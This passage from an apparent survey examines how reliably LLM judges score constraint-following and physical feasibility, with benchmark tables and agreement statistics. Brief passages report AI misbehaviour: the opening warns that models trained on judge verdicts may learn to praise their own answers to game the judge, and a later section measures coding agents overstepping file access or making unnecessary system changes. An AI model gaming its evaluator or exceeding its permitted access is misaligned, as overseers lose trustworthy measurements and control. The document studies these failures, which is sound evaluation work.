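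Positive distractors may still sway judges, because the prompt told these judges to be sceptical and do their own calculations, which could have weakened the effect. A direct test would show judges the same violating answer with and without the distractor and compare the false-acceptance rates. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) uses similar edits on factual questions, making wrong answers sound certain or adding a reference to a paper. One of its wrong answers calls it "an indisputable fact" that hair and nails grow after death, while the correct answer is worded plainly. Such tests become more important if a model trained on a judge's verdicts learns to praise its own answers.

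### One answer told to comply, one told to violate

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) measure how well assistants keep to users' constraints over 50-turn conversations. They needed a judge to score the answers, so they first tested four candidates. They randomly paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks and had Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2 each write two answers per pair, with instructions to satisfy the constraint in one and violate it in the other. This gave 2,000 answers, half of each kind.

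| Judge | Correct on complying answers | Correct on violating answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 84.9% | 98.1% | 91.50% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 87.9% | 98.4% | 93.15% |
| GPT-oss 120B | 88.3% | 98.8% | 93.55% |
| GLM-4.7 | 91.1% | 98.6% | 94.85% |

The test has equal numbers of complying and violating answers, so overall accuracy is also balanced accuracy. All four judges were too strict, rejecting 9% to 15% of the complying answers while accepting less than 2% of the violating ones.

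Some of those rejections may have been correct. Canaverde and colleagues checked only a subset of the answers by hand, and an answer written to satisfy a constraint can still break it. One of their constraints allows no word longer than nine letters. If the "complying" answer contains a single ten-letter word, a careful judge will reject it, and the test will count a false rejection. An answer written to break this constraint is much less likely to be mislabeled, since it needs only one long word.

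The selection of constraints also made the test easier. Canaverde and colleagues kept a constraint only if three judges agreed on at least 70% of the answers they tried it on, and those judges were three of the four candidates in the table. They also dropped constraints that ordinary answers often satisfy by default. The rest mostly concern style, format, language and length, such as replying entirely in Dutch, which an English reply violates in every sentence. The 98% detection rates therefore apply to fairly clear-cut constraints and can't be assumed to hold for a judge deciding whether a dessert needs an oven.

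Canaverde and colleagues chose GPT-oss 120B as the judge for the main benchmark because it was cheaper to run than GLM-4.7 and nearly as accurate. Some of their conversations have three constraints, and an answer passes only if the judge finds that it meets all three. If the judge's errors are independent, it would pass a faultless answer in these conversations only 69% of the time (0.883 cubed). The benchmark may therefore understate how well assistants follow several constraints at once.

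Judge errors are less likely to explain the benchmark's main result, that assistants get worse as a conversation goes on. With a single constraint, average accuracy fell by 26 percentage points between the first turn and the fiftieth. The judge assesses each answer separately, so constant error rates would lower both early and late scores. They couldn't produce a decline unless later answers were harder to judge.

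### The same answer in different words

A judge's verdict shouldn't depend on details that are irrelevant to the constraint. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 141 requests containing 653 constraints in total. The answers are ordinary output from a small model, Qwen3-4B. People labelled each constraint as satisfied ("yes"), partly satisfied ("partial") or violated ("no"). Three people labelled the same tenth of the requests and agreed closely (kappa 0.88).

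Lee and colleagues built rewrites of answers that leave every label unchanged. For example, one request asks for two sentences without the letter "e", and the answer breaks this rule with "A fox hops near a lone tree." One rewrite replaces a few words in the other sentence and another swaps the two sentences, so both still break the rule. A model produced 282 rewrites, and the researchers kept the 201 that people confirmed did not change the labels. They also varied the judge's prompt by reordering the constraints, reformatting the list, or moving the sections around.

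The judge received all of a request's constraints at once and gave a verdict on each. The last three columns below show how often a verdict changed when Lee and colleagues repeated an input with random sampling, rearranged the prompt, or reworded the answer. For repeated inputs, the figure is the share of pairs of runs with different verdicts. The bottom row shows a hypothetical judge that always says "yes".

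| Judge | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Same input again | Prompt rearranged | Answer reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 85.8% | 0.60 | 3.3% | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 82.8% | 0.64 | 2.5% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.1% | 0.61 | 2.6% | 6.4% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 80.9% | 0.62 | 7.4% | 8.6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.5% | 0.59 | 4.5% | 9.0% | 7.5% |
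| Qwen3.5-4B | 85.3% | 0.53 | 12.8% | 6.3% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.0% | 0.44 | 18.1% | 10.5% | 4.5% |
| Always "yes" | 85.0% | 0.31 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

People labelled 555 of the 653 constraints "yes", so always answering "yes" would be right 85% of the time. Only three of the eleven set-ups that Lee and colleagues tested beat that. The LLM judges do much better than this baseline on macro F1, which weights the three labels equally. They were weakest on "partial", and most of them labelled "partial" constraints "yes" more often than "partial". Perfect stability also means little on its own, as the bottom row shows.

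Lee and colleagues report that judges are often more sensitive to changes in the prompt than to changes in the answer. Their main measure of instability under repetition counts a constraint as unstable if any of five runs differs, so it overstates the effect of repetition relative to a single change of wording. The pairwise figures in the table allow a fairer comparison, and they show that rearranging the prompt changed about twice as many verdicts as repeating it did, for both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without reasoning. This comparison still isn't exact, because Lee and colleagues turned random sampling off when they varied the wording.

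Changes to the input can correct verdicts as well as introduce errors. When GPT-5.2 ran without reasoning, rearranging the prompt changed whether its verdict was correct in 7.1% of cases. Of those changes, 64% were from correct to wrong and the rest from wrong to correct, for a net loss of about two percentage points. Rewording the answers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a net gain of more than one point. Because opposite changes partly cancel, average accuracy hides much of the instability, which matters more to someone relying on a single verdict.

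Reasoning before the verdict raised macro F1 for all four models that Lee and colleagues tested with and without it, but it didn't always make them more stable. For Claude Haiku 4.5, disagreement between repeated runs rose from 1.55% to 7.35%. Most judges were least stable on requests with only two constraints. Lee and colleagues suggest that longer lists of constraints may break a request into clearer questions.

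### Deliberate and accidental violations

A test with planted violations can make a judge look better than it would be in use, because deliberate violations may be easier to see than accidental ones. For example, SEQUOR's collection also includes the constraint "Don't use the word 'and'". A model told to break it can use the word in every sentence, whereas a model trying to follow it may use "and" only once, by accident, in the fourth paragraph, and the judge has to find that one word.

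Yang and colleagues tried to make planted violations harder to detect. They replaced a few rules in each service agent's instructions with plausible ones incompatible with the originals, so the agent can break the original rules without setting out to. A simulated customer steers the conversation towards the replacements. They kept a replacement only if one judge confirmed that it changed the agent's behaviour and another judge, who saw the original rule, failed to notice a violation. The resulting 318 dialogues cover airlines, healthcare and insurance, and contain an average of 3.7 violations each.

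Judges missed violations much more often in this test than in SEQUOR. GPT-5 missed between 16% and 22%, depending on the industry. Gemini 3 Pro missed the fewest, between 5% and 9%, and GPT-4o missed nearly half.

Besides subtlety, the two tests differ in what the judges had to do. SEQUOR's judges received one answer and one constraint, while Yang and colleagues' judges had to work out which of many rules applied to each turn of a long dialogue. When Yang and colleagues reviewed 256 violations that GPT-5 had missed, they found that it had matched the turn to the wrong rule in 180 of them. Their selection method may also have let in some mislabelled cases, since a judge will report no violation when there isn't one.

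Testing a judge on ordinary model answers avoids the problem of deliberate violations, but people then have to label whether each answer satisfies its constraints. In *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), people marked 12.6% of 486 constraint checks on such answers as not satisfied, while the judge marked only 5.3%.

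## Agreement with people on ordinary model answers

When people label ordinary model answers, or check labels that models have made, they often disagree about whether an answer meets a constraint.

### A comparison with human raters in 2024

Ferraz and colleagues took 294 of their requests from real users, which contained 982 constraints, and had two small open models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, write the answers. Two pools of crowd workers independently labelled each constraint as satisfied or violated, and the researchers added a third label. They then rechecked the 28.3% of cases in which the two crowd labels and two GPT-4 judges didn't all agree, and used their own final label as the reference.

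Cohen's kappa between the two crowd labels was only 0.44. If each pool of crowd workers accepted about 81% of the answers, as in the reference labels, that kappa corresponds to raw agreement on about 83% of the constraints.

The table scores people and judges against the reference labels.

| Rater | Macro F1 | F1 on violating answers |
|---|---|---|
| First crowd label | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Second crowd label | 0.80 | 0.67 |
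| GPT-4-Turbo, one constraint at a time, with reasoning | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4, one constraint at a time | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, all constraints at once, with reasoning | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Mistral 7B, one constraint at a time, with reasoning | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| Always "satisfied" | 0.45 | 0 |

The best judge nearly matched the weaker of the two crowd labels and cost about $8, compared with $300. The small open models did little better than a rater who always says "satisfied", and Ferraz and colleagues concluded that open models were not yet reliable judges.

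They also compared each rater with the majority vote of the three human labels, which gave a kappa of 0.77 for the first crowd label and 0.50 for GPT-4-Turbo. This comparison favours the crowd workers, because each of their labels is one of the three votes. GPT-4-Turbo scored 0.58 against the researchers' labels alone, and the second crowd label scored 0.60. The published figures may not be Cohen's kappa in the strict sense, because the paper reports −0.09 for a rater who always says "satisfied", and that rater's kappa should be exactly 0.

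### How RubricEval gets its labels

RubricEval, the 2026 test set by Pan and colleagues, is larger, and models made most of its labels. The researchers started with 4,273 requests from existing benchmarks and the 20,685 criteria that came with them, all of which people had written or checked. For each request they picked one of nine open models at random to write the answer. They then labelled the answers in three stages:

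1. Four judges (Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) each marked the whole checklist for an answer in one pass. The researchers dropped every criterion on which all four agreed.
2. The same judges assessed each remaining criterion separately and gave reasons. Where they now agreed, their shared verdict became the label. These 2,034 items form the easy set.
3. For the rest, two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the four judges' reasons and gave their own verdicts. The 1,452 items on which these two agreed form the hard set, and the researchers dropped the others.

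Together the two sets contain 3,486 verdicts. Pan and colleagues first tried the method on 506 items that two people had labelled. They took these from cases in which judges disagreed, and doubled the number of items by having GPT-4.1 edit each answer to reverse its label. When the four judges agreed, they matched the human label 96.6% of the time. When they split, a majority vote matched it 69.5% of the time, compared with 79.9% for o3 alone and 85.4% for the two arbitrators together.

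The next table shows balanced accuracy, for which random guessing would score 50%. Pan and colleagues ran only four of these judges on both sets.

| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | | 83.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | | 79.9% |
| GPT-oss 120B | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | | 72.3% |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
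| GPT-4.1 | | 63.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | | 55.7% |

The 2024 conclusion about open models no longer holds in general, since the open GPT-oss 120B did better on the hard set than GPT-5.1. Small open models are still weak, with Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B scoring about 65% even on the easy set. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) used the mid-sized open model Gemma 4 31B to judge constraints on drafted documents and reported an F1 score of 0.73 against human labels.

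### Why the hard set exaggerates everyday error

An item is in the hard set because four judges disagreed about it twice. When four judges split on a yes/no question, at least one must be wrong, so their average accuracy on such items can't exceed 75%, even if they rarely err on other items. The table includes three of the four, which scored 63%, 59% and 56%. GPT-4o wasn't one of the four, but many of the same items are probably difficult for it too.

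The hard set makes up only 7% of the original 20,685 criteria, so GPT-4o's balanced accuracy of 56% on it is a poor guide to the model's accuracy in ordinary use. If GPT-4o would have been right on 96% of the criteria that the researchers dropped, its accuracy over all the criteria would be about 93%. The 96% is an assumption, and the calculation treats balanced accuracy as plain accuracy.

The table ranks o3 first, but every label in the hard set is a verdict that o3 itself gave after reading the other judges' reasons. Its score therefore partly measures how often it reaches the same verdict without those reasons. This advantage is limited, since DeepSeek-R1 had the same role and scored only 73.6%. Gemini 3 Pro had no part in the labelling and has a slightly higher macro F1 than o3 (0.795 against 0.791), so it may well be the best judge in the table.

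Pan and colleagues also had two people label a random sample of 160 items from both sets. The people's labels matched the published ones in 85.0% of cases, with a kappa of 0.70. A sample of this size leaves a margin of error of about five or six percentage points, and the published figure doesn't separate easy items from hard ones. If the labels in the hard set are right 85% of the time, and a judge's errors are independent of the label errors, then a judge with true accuracy a would score:

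measured accuracy = 0.85 × a + 0.15 × (1 − a)

If the labels are 85% accurate, a perfect judge would score only 85%. Correcting for label errors, and treating balanced accuracy as plain accuracy, raises GPT-4o's score from 56% to 59%, GPT-5.1's from 72% to 82% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 83% to 97%. Label errors explain almost none of GPT-4o's poor result, but they make it hard to rank the best judges or to say how much they could improve. The labels may be more than 85% accurate, because Pan and colleagues thought some of the automatic labels were more objective than the human ones.

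### 97% on one test and 56% on another

On the dataset of meal plans, schedules and workouts described earlier, GPT-4o judged 97% of the constraints correctly. It scored 56% on RubricEval's hard set. The choice of measure doesn't explain the gap, because GPT-4o's balanced accuracy on the arithmetic dataset was also about 97%.

Most of the gap seems to come from how the researchers chose the items. The arithmetic items were not selected for disagreement among judges. Within RubricEval, GPT-4o scores 56% on the hard set and 84% on the easy set, although both sets draw on the same benchmarks. Even the easy set contains only criteria that at least one judge got wrong when marking the whole checklist.

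The kind of constraint probably matters too. The calories in a meal plan have a correct total, while many of RubricEval's criteria concern tone, topic or whether an answer stays in character. But GPT-4o was no more accurate on RubricEval's numerical criteria. It correctly judged 68.7% of the criteria that set a numerical limit, compared with 71.2% of all criteria in the two sets. Some of the numerical criteria require finding and counting things in a text, such as checking whether each explanation cites at least three clues, which is a different skill from adding up listed calories.

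### One criterion at a time, or the whole checklist

Pan and colleagues compared four ways of running a judge on a subset of their items. The judge assessed either one criterion per call or the whole checklist at once, and either gave reasons before its verdict or returned only the verdict. The figures are balanced accuracies.

| Set-up | Qwen2.5 32B | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1, easy items | GPT-4.1, hard items |
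|---|---|---|---|---|
| One criterion, with reasoning | 77.4% | 82.2% | 95.7% | 63.2% |
| One criterion, verdict only | 69.0% | 75.5% | 86.5% | 56.0% |
| Whole checklist, with reasoning | 69.9% | 70.4% | 79.8% | 59.0% |
| Whole checklist, verdict only | 61.0% | 63.4% | 69.1% | 50.5% |

Reasoning improved both judges by seven to nine points, whether they judged the criteria separately or all at once. With reasoning, judging the criteria separately scored higher than judging them all at once, by 7.5 points for Qwen2.5 and almost 12 for GPT-4.1. Pan and colleagues suggest that a judge given the whole checklist is more likely to overlook individual criteria.

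The test's design favours judging each criterion separately, though. Items were selected because verdicts on whole checklists had differed, and the labels in the easy set are verdicts that the four judges reached one criterion at a time, with reasons. GPT-4.1 was one of those judges, so its 95.7% on easy items mostly shows that it repeats its own earlier verdicts.

The comparison is fairer on the hard items, because the four judges had disagreed about them in both formats. With reasoning, separate judging gained 4 points for GPT-4.1 and 5 for Qwen2.5 on these items, compared with 16 and 11 on the easy ones. Some of that difference may arise because judges are close to guessing on hard items in either format. The 2024 study by Ferraz and colleagues supports the finding independently, since it didn't select constraints by judge disagreement. Its GPT-4-Turbo judge's macro F1 rose from 0.72 to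 0.79 when it assessed constraints separately, with reasoning in both cases. The advantage of separate judging is probably real but smaller than RubricEval's overall figures suggest.

The format also affects how closely judges agree with each other. Pan and colleagues had GPT-4o, Qwen3 235B and GPT-5.1 score the same answers from a small model. When the judges scored whole checklists at once without giving reasons, GPT-5.1 gave the model 55% and GPT-4o gave it 80%. When they scored one criterion at a time and gave reasons, the scores ranged from 62% to 74%. This comparison uses no reference labels, so the selection of items can't have biased it, but it doesn't show which judge was right. Scoring each criterion separately also takes more calls, ten for a checklist of ten criteria.

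### High agreement when violations are rare

*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 4,000 requests for marketing emails, product reviews and similar texts, each with up to 20 constraints. Code checks most constraints, and GPT-4o-mini judges the other nine, such as keeping to a given tone or supporting every claim with evidence. It scores each answer on a ten-point scale, and a score of half or more counts as "satisfied", so a neutral 5 appears to be enough to pass.

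Two experts labelled 250 of the answers. The judge's agreement with them was 0.82 and 0.83, and their agreement with each other was 0.94. Purpura and colleagues take this as evidence of high reliability, but they don't name the agreement measure, and the meaning of the figures depends heavily on which one they used.

Suppose 0.82 is the share of identical verdicts, so the judge and the expert disagreed on 18% of answers. The judge accepted about 95% of answers, averaged over the benchmark's nine constraints and seven models. If it did the same in the sample, it rejected 5%, so at most 5 of the 18 percentage points of disagreement can be false rejections. The other 13 or more are answers that the judge accepted and the expert rejected. Even if all the judge's rejections were right, it would have missed more than three quarters of the violations the expert saw. A judge that accepted everything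 would have agreed with the expert on 77% to 87% of the answers. If 0.82 is instead a kappa, the judge was very good.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures. The study covers coding agents, in which a language model edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task. Three annotators read the logs of 200 runs and answered four yes/no questions about each run. The majority answer to each question became the reference label. The table shows each judge's raw agreement with these labels, with kappa in brackets.

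| Question about the run | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent read the required files and no others? | 96.5% (0.85) | 85.0% (0.08) | 85.0% (−0.01) |
| Did it carry out the task as instructed? | 72.0% (0.37) | 68.5% (−0.12) | 70.5% (−0.03) |
| Did it avoid unnecessary changes to the system? | 92.5% (−0.01) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 74.0% (−0.01) |
| Did it avoid wasting computing resources? | 93.5% (−0.02) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 48.0% (0.01) |

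Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with people about wasted resources in 98% of runs, yet its kappa is slightly below zero. An agreement of 98% leaves four disagreements in 200 runs. The figures fit a case in which people flagged two runs and Claude flagged two others:

P<sub>o</sub> = 196/200 = 0.98

P<sub>e</sub> = 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9802

kappa = (0.98 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802) ≈ −0.01

The negative kappa implies that Claude caught none of the violations that people saw, since even one shared flag would have made it clearly positive. With so few violations, this is weak evidence of how Claude would do on a larger number. Do and colleagues attribute the near-zero kappas on the last two questions to the small number of violations.

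Rarity doesn't explain the poor results on whether the agent carried out its task, the question on which two of the three judges had their lowest raw agreement. Claude's agreement and kappa on this question imply a chance agreement of about 72%. Chance agreement can't exceed the agreement of a rater who always gives the people's most common verdict, so such a rater would have matched the people in at least about 72% of runs. That is at least as often as Gemini 3 Flash and more often than the other two judges. Gemini's kappa of 0.37 shows that its verdicts still carry some information.

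Do and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the length of the logs. The judge has to follow everything the agent did and then decide whether the combined result fulfils the task. The question also covers the whole request, whereas the question about files, on which Gemini did best, only requires comparing the log with a given list.

### What agreement with people can show

Disagreement among people limits what a comparison with them can establish, but a judge can agree with a person more often than two people agree with each other. Suppose two people each give the right label 91% of the time and err independently. They agree with each other in about 84% of cases (0.91² + 0.09²), close to the estimate for Ferraz and colleagues' crowd workers. A flawless judge would agree with each of them 91% of the time. A judge that matched one of them 95% of the time would have to share some of that person's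 mistakes.

In Purpura and colleagues' study, by contrast, the two experts agreed with each other much more often than with GPT-4o-mini, so a better judge could match the experts far more often despite their disagreements.

The calculation assumes that each constraint has a right answer. One user in Ferraz and colleagues' paper wanted a Twitter post with no hashtags, in a "funny and mean tone". Anyone can check for hashtags by looking, but two people may disagree about the tone without either being wrong. In that case, a judge that differs from the reference label hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

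Researchers can remove such cases, but this makes the test easier. The annotators for *IF-RewardBench* (2026) judged each constraint and wrote a short justification. They dropped any comparison between two answers that they found ambiguous, for example when both answers broke a constraint but one broke it less severely. Pan and colleagues dropped every item on which o3 and DeepSeek-R1 disagreed, and acknowledge that this may exclude some truly hard cases.

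Agreement can also overstate how accurate a judge is, because two raters can make the same mistake. Suppose the mushroom soup in the dinner menu is made with beef stock, which appears only in the shopping list. The soup then needs a meat-free version, but the menu has none. If a person and a judge both go by the name "mushroom soup", they will wrongly agree that the menu satisfies the meat rule.

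If a person and a judge each misjudge 10% of answers, they agree on 80% when their errors never coincide, 82% when the errors are independent, and 100% when they misjudge the same answers. The judge's accuracy is 90% in all three cases.

Some labelling methods miss errors that all raters share, because people recheck only the items on which raters disagree. Ferraz and colleagues reviewed 28.3% of their constraints a second time and kept their first label for the rest, so an error shared by the crowd workers, the GPT-4 judges and the researchers would have remained. Pan and colleagues dropped the criteria on which the four judges agreed at the first stage. In their trial on human-labelled items, unanimous verdicts were wrong 3.4% of the time.

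*Counsel* (2026), a dataset of judges' verdicts on agents' runs, has a similar gap. Its annotators reviewed only runs in which a judge had flagged at least one error. Their labels show how often a flag was justified, but not how many violations the judges missed. To estimate that number, people would have to label a random sample of the runs that no judge had flagged, ideally without knowing the judges' verdicts.

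## Judging physical feasibility

As the dinner example showed, checking a physical constraint often takes knowledge that the request doesn't supply. A request states a few limits, such as a broken oven, but whether a plan works also depends on how strong, large, hot or far away things are, which people rarely write down.

*MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) is a collection of everyday problems in which someone has to reach a goal with a short list of objects. In one, a hotel guest has spilled red wine on the carpet. The guest has a bottle opener, a plastic cup, a toothbrush, a sealed bottle of mineral water, sugar, a white towel, soap and a hair dryer. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) gives an example answer: blot up the wine, open the water with the opener, mix it with soap, scrub the stain with the toothbrush, then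 blot and dry it.

A program could confirm that every object in the answer is on the list, but not that the opener will open the bottle. An opener works on a metal crown cap, not a screw top, and the problem doesn't describe the cap.

In other cases the missing fact concerns a material. Another example answer from Deshpande and colleagues suggests starting a fire with a belt by rubbing the leather against flint or steel to make sparks. The answer reads well but wouldn't work. Leather doesn't strike sparks, though a steel buckle might.

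The formal checker VAL can check whether a Blocksworld plan works by replaying it. Checking an answer about a carpet stain the same way would mean staining a carpet and trying the answer. Tian and colleagues instead asked people to read each answer and decide whether it would work, and later researchers have asked models. The reference labels are therefore opinions about written answers rather than results of physical tests.

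### People rating GPT-4's answers in 2023

Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 write the problems in three passes. The first version sets a goal and lists some objects. The second adds a property that rules out an earlier solution, and the third adds objects that are probably useless. Three people then judged whether each finished problem had a solution, and their agreement averaged a Cohen's kappa of 0.67. They found 1,306 of the 1,683 problems solvable and 377 unsolvable. The researchers dropped a further 7% of problems as ambiguous or contradictory.

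"Solvable" meant solvable in a safe and reasonable way. The raters' instructions give the example of someone who wants to reheat takeaway food with only a car engine as a heat source. The instructions label this problem unsolvable because cooking on an engine isn't safe. An engine gets hot enough to warm food, so this label depends on what a rater finds acceptable as well as on physics.

People also rated GPT-4's answer to each problem. An answer counted as feasible only if the approach solved the problem and every step was achievable. On the solvable problems, 37.5% of GPT-4's answers were infeasible and only 18.9% were both feasible and efficient. The remaining 43.6% either worked but included unnecessary steps or wrongly claimed that the problem had no solution.

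The right response to an unsolvable problem is to explain why it can't be done, but GPT-4 seldom did. In a sample of 323 problems, 2.1% of its answers correctly identified an unsolvable problem, compared with 9.9% of answers from people new to the task. Tian and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training to be helpful may be partly responsible.

They also read 200 of the infeasible answers and sorted the errors. The last column below adds what a judge would need in order to notice each kind.

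| Error | Share of errors | What a judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| Using a tool in a physically impossible way, such as stapling tape onto broken glasses | 42.4% | knowledge of the tool |
| Steps that don't lead to the goal, such as cutting up a comforter to pack it | 17.7% | an understanding of the goal |
| Using a tool that isn't available | 16.9% | the list in the problem |
| Misjudging space, such as putting a shoe box inside a DVD case | 10.8% | typical sizes |
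| Ignoring a stated constraint | 9.5% | the constraint in the problem |

A judge could catch 26.4% of these errors by comparing the answer with the text of the problem. Another 53.2% involve impossible uses of tools or misjudged space, and catching those usually requires knowledge that isn't in the problem.

### How firm the human labels are

The raters agreed with each other fairly well (kappa 0.71), but the published results contain a contradiction. For 88.0% of the 323 sampled problems, raters accepted at least one person's answer as a working solution, so by their own standard at most 12% of the problems were unsolvable. Yet they credited Anthropic's Claude 2 with correctly identifying an unsolvable problem in 16.5% of its answers. For at least 4.5% of the problems, or about 15, the raters must have accepted both a solution and a claim that no solution exists.

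Some raters may also have lacked the knowledge to judge particular answers. Tian and colleagues found that people did worse than GPT-4 on specialised problems, such as getting aphids off flowers with garlic, eggshells and dish soap. They recruited the raters from a different crowd platform, but the paper doesn't report any special training in gardening for them either. A rater who doesn't know that garlic repels aphids would struggle to judge whether the plan works.

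Raters also sometimes missed a quicker solution and called a roundabout one efficient. To correct for this, the researchers used the worst of the three labels for solutions to solvable problems, instead of the majority label. Their example concerns only efficiency, but if the same rule also decided feasibility, one doubtful rater would be enough to label an answer infeasible. If three raters each wrongly doubted 5% of working answers, independently of one another, about 14% of them would be labeled infeasible (1 − 0.95³), so the 37.5% could be somewhat too high.

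*MacGyver* does not test models as evaluators of these answers. In its closest experiment, models checked whether each step of their own answer was physically feasible, revised the answer, and repeated the process until no change was needed. On 180 solvable problems, this cut GPT-4's share of infeasible answers by 9.7 percentage points but didn't help Claude 2 or Llama 2. Llama 2 always judged its first answer to be mistaken, so its verdicts did not distinguish feasible answers from infeasible ones.

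As with the self-checking loops in Blocksworld, GPT-4's improvement doesn't show how accurate its verdicts were, because Tian and colleagues didn't compare them with the raters' labels.

### Three prompts in place of the raters

Human ratings are slow and expensive, and Tian and colleagues report that standard scores based on similarity to reference answers correlated only weakly with human judgement (0.07 to 0.12). Later papers that use the MacGyver problems have therefore turned to LLM judges, and each paper uses a different prompt.

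In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models produce answers that are both good and original. They combined a judge's quality score with the share of short word sequences in the answer that don't occur in the model's training data. For MacGyver, they prompted the judge to check five criteria and add a point for each one the answer meets.

Deshpande and colleagues trained small models on the word-association game Codenames and tested whether the training made them more creative in general. Their judge gives one score from 1 to 5 for feasibility and a second score for efficiency. The feasibility score includes whether the answer is right about the problem being solvable.

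In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had several copies of a model discuss and revise each other's answers. Their judge scores feasibility separately, from 1 to 10.

| | Padmakumar and colleagues | Deshpande and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the score covers | tools, physical limits, practicality and presentation, added together | solvability and feasibility | feasibility |
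| Scale | up to 5 points | 1 to 5 | 1 to 10 |
| Judge | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3.5 397B |
| Human check | 50 answers, correlation of 0.62 | none reported | 120 pairs, 81.0% agreement on overall preference |

Deshpande and colleagues' paper gives two names for the second judge. The main text lists Claude Opus 4.7 for all judging, while the notes beside the MacGyver prompt list Gemini 2.5 Flash.

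### An impossible answer with three points out of five

Tian and colleagues' instructions for raters include a classic problem that shows how the additive scale works. Someone with a candle, a small open paper box, thumbtacks and matches has to fix the candle to the wall so that wax doesn't drip on the table below. The good solution is to pin the box to the wall and stand the candle in it.

Suppose a model instead proposes a neat three-step plan: pin the candle directly to the wall with thumbtacks, put the box on the table underneath, and light the candle so that the wax falls into the box. The model adds that the tacks hold the candle while the box protects the table. The instructions describe a similar plan as infeasible, partly because it isn't clear how thumbtacks could hold the candle tightly against the wall.

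The table applies Padmakumar and colleagues' criteria to this answer.

| Criterion, in short | Point? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the given objects | yes | candle, tacks, box and matches are all on the list |
| Understands what the objects can and can't do | arguable | right about the box and matches, wrong about the tacks |
| Respects physical constraints | no | the tacks can't hold the candle |
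| Is practical and likely to work | no | the candle falls |
| Is complete, well structured and clearly explained | yes | three ordered steps and a reason |

The answer earns two points, or three if the judge is generous about the second criterion. The wording doesn't make the last point depend on the earlier ones. Padmakumar and colleagues did include such a condition in their prompt for judging stories, which awards the fifth point only if the story also meets all the other criteria.

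The judge can be stricter than the wording of its scoring criteria. In one example, a diver's goggles are fogging up and the hand soap bottle is empty, but the answer recommends applying a thin layer of hand soap. The judge flagged the empty bottle, gave one point for using the available objects, and withheld the rest because of this "critical flaw", although it also called the steps logically structured.

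Even the only point the judge awarded was for a criterion that the answer failed. The answer tells the diver to rinse the goggles under a tap, but the problem doesn't list a tap. A simple comparison with the list of objects would have found this error.

The same judge gave four points to a plan for clearing up a broken vase, though its evaluation expressed doubt that the plan's damaged dustpan would pick up the smaller shards. That score is reasonable if the dustpan works, but if it doesn't, the plan loses only one point for leaving broken glass on the floor.

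### A gate instead of a deduction

The steps of a physical plan depend on each other. If the candle falls off the wall, a well-placed box and a clear explanation don't compensate for it. Tian and colleagues' rule for human raters reflects this, as does the definition of a valid plan in Blocksworld. A score can follow the same rule by multiplying instead of adding:

score = F<sub>1</sub> × F<sub>2</sub> × … × F<sub>n</sub> × quality

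Here F<sub>i</sub> is 1 if step i is possible and 0 if it isn't, and quality covers things like efficiency and clarity. The approach as a whole also has to reach the goal, which can be added as another factor that is either 0 or 1.

Using a feasibility gate can change which model ranks first. Suppose one model solves 40% of problems perfectly, for five points each, and answers that it can't solve the rest, for the minimum of one point each. It averages 2.6. A second model always writes tidy but impossible plans that get three points each, so it averages 3.0 and ranks first without solving anything. With a gate that gives impossible plans 0, the second model would average 0.

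The problem also carries over into measures built on the quality score. Padmakumar and colleagues define novelty as the harmonic mean of quality q and originality o, both between 0 and 1:

novelty = 2qo / (q + o)

This gives 0 when quality is 0, so it would exclude impossible answers if the judge gave them no credit. But an impossible answer with a quality of 0.5 and an originality of 0.8 has a novelty of 0.62. Impossible uses of objects might even tend to be original in this sense, since people have less reason to write about them.

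With a gate, false rejections accumulate, as they do under the all-must-pass rule. A judge that wrongly rejects 2% of possible steps, with independent errors, would fail about 18% of faultless ten-step plans. A gate also gives the same result to a plan with one easily fixed flaw and a plan that is hopeless throughout. Tian and colleagues dealt with this in their comparison of people and models by putting partly wrong and mostly wrong answers in separate categories, while counting both as wrong. A judge could do the same and name the step that fails.

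Deshpande and colleagues already include a partial feasibility check in another prompt, which has the judge rate unusual uses for everyday objects. They instruct it not to count irrelevant or impossible uses as creative, but it may still misapply this rule to a case like the leather belt.

### When one score covers solvability and feasibility

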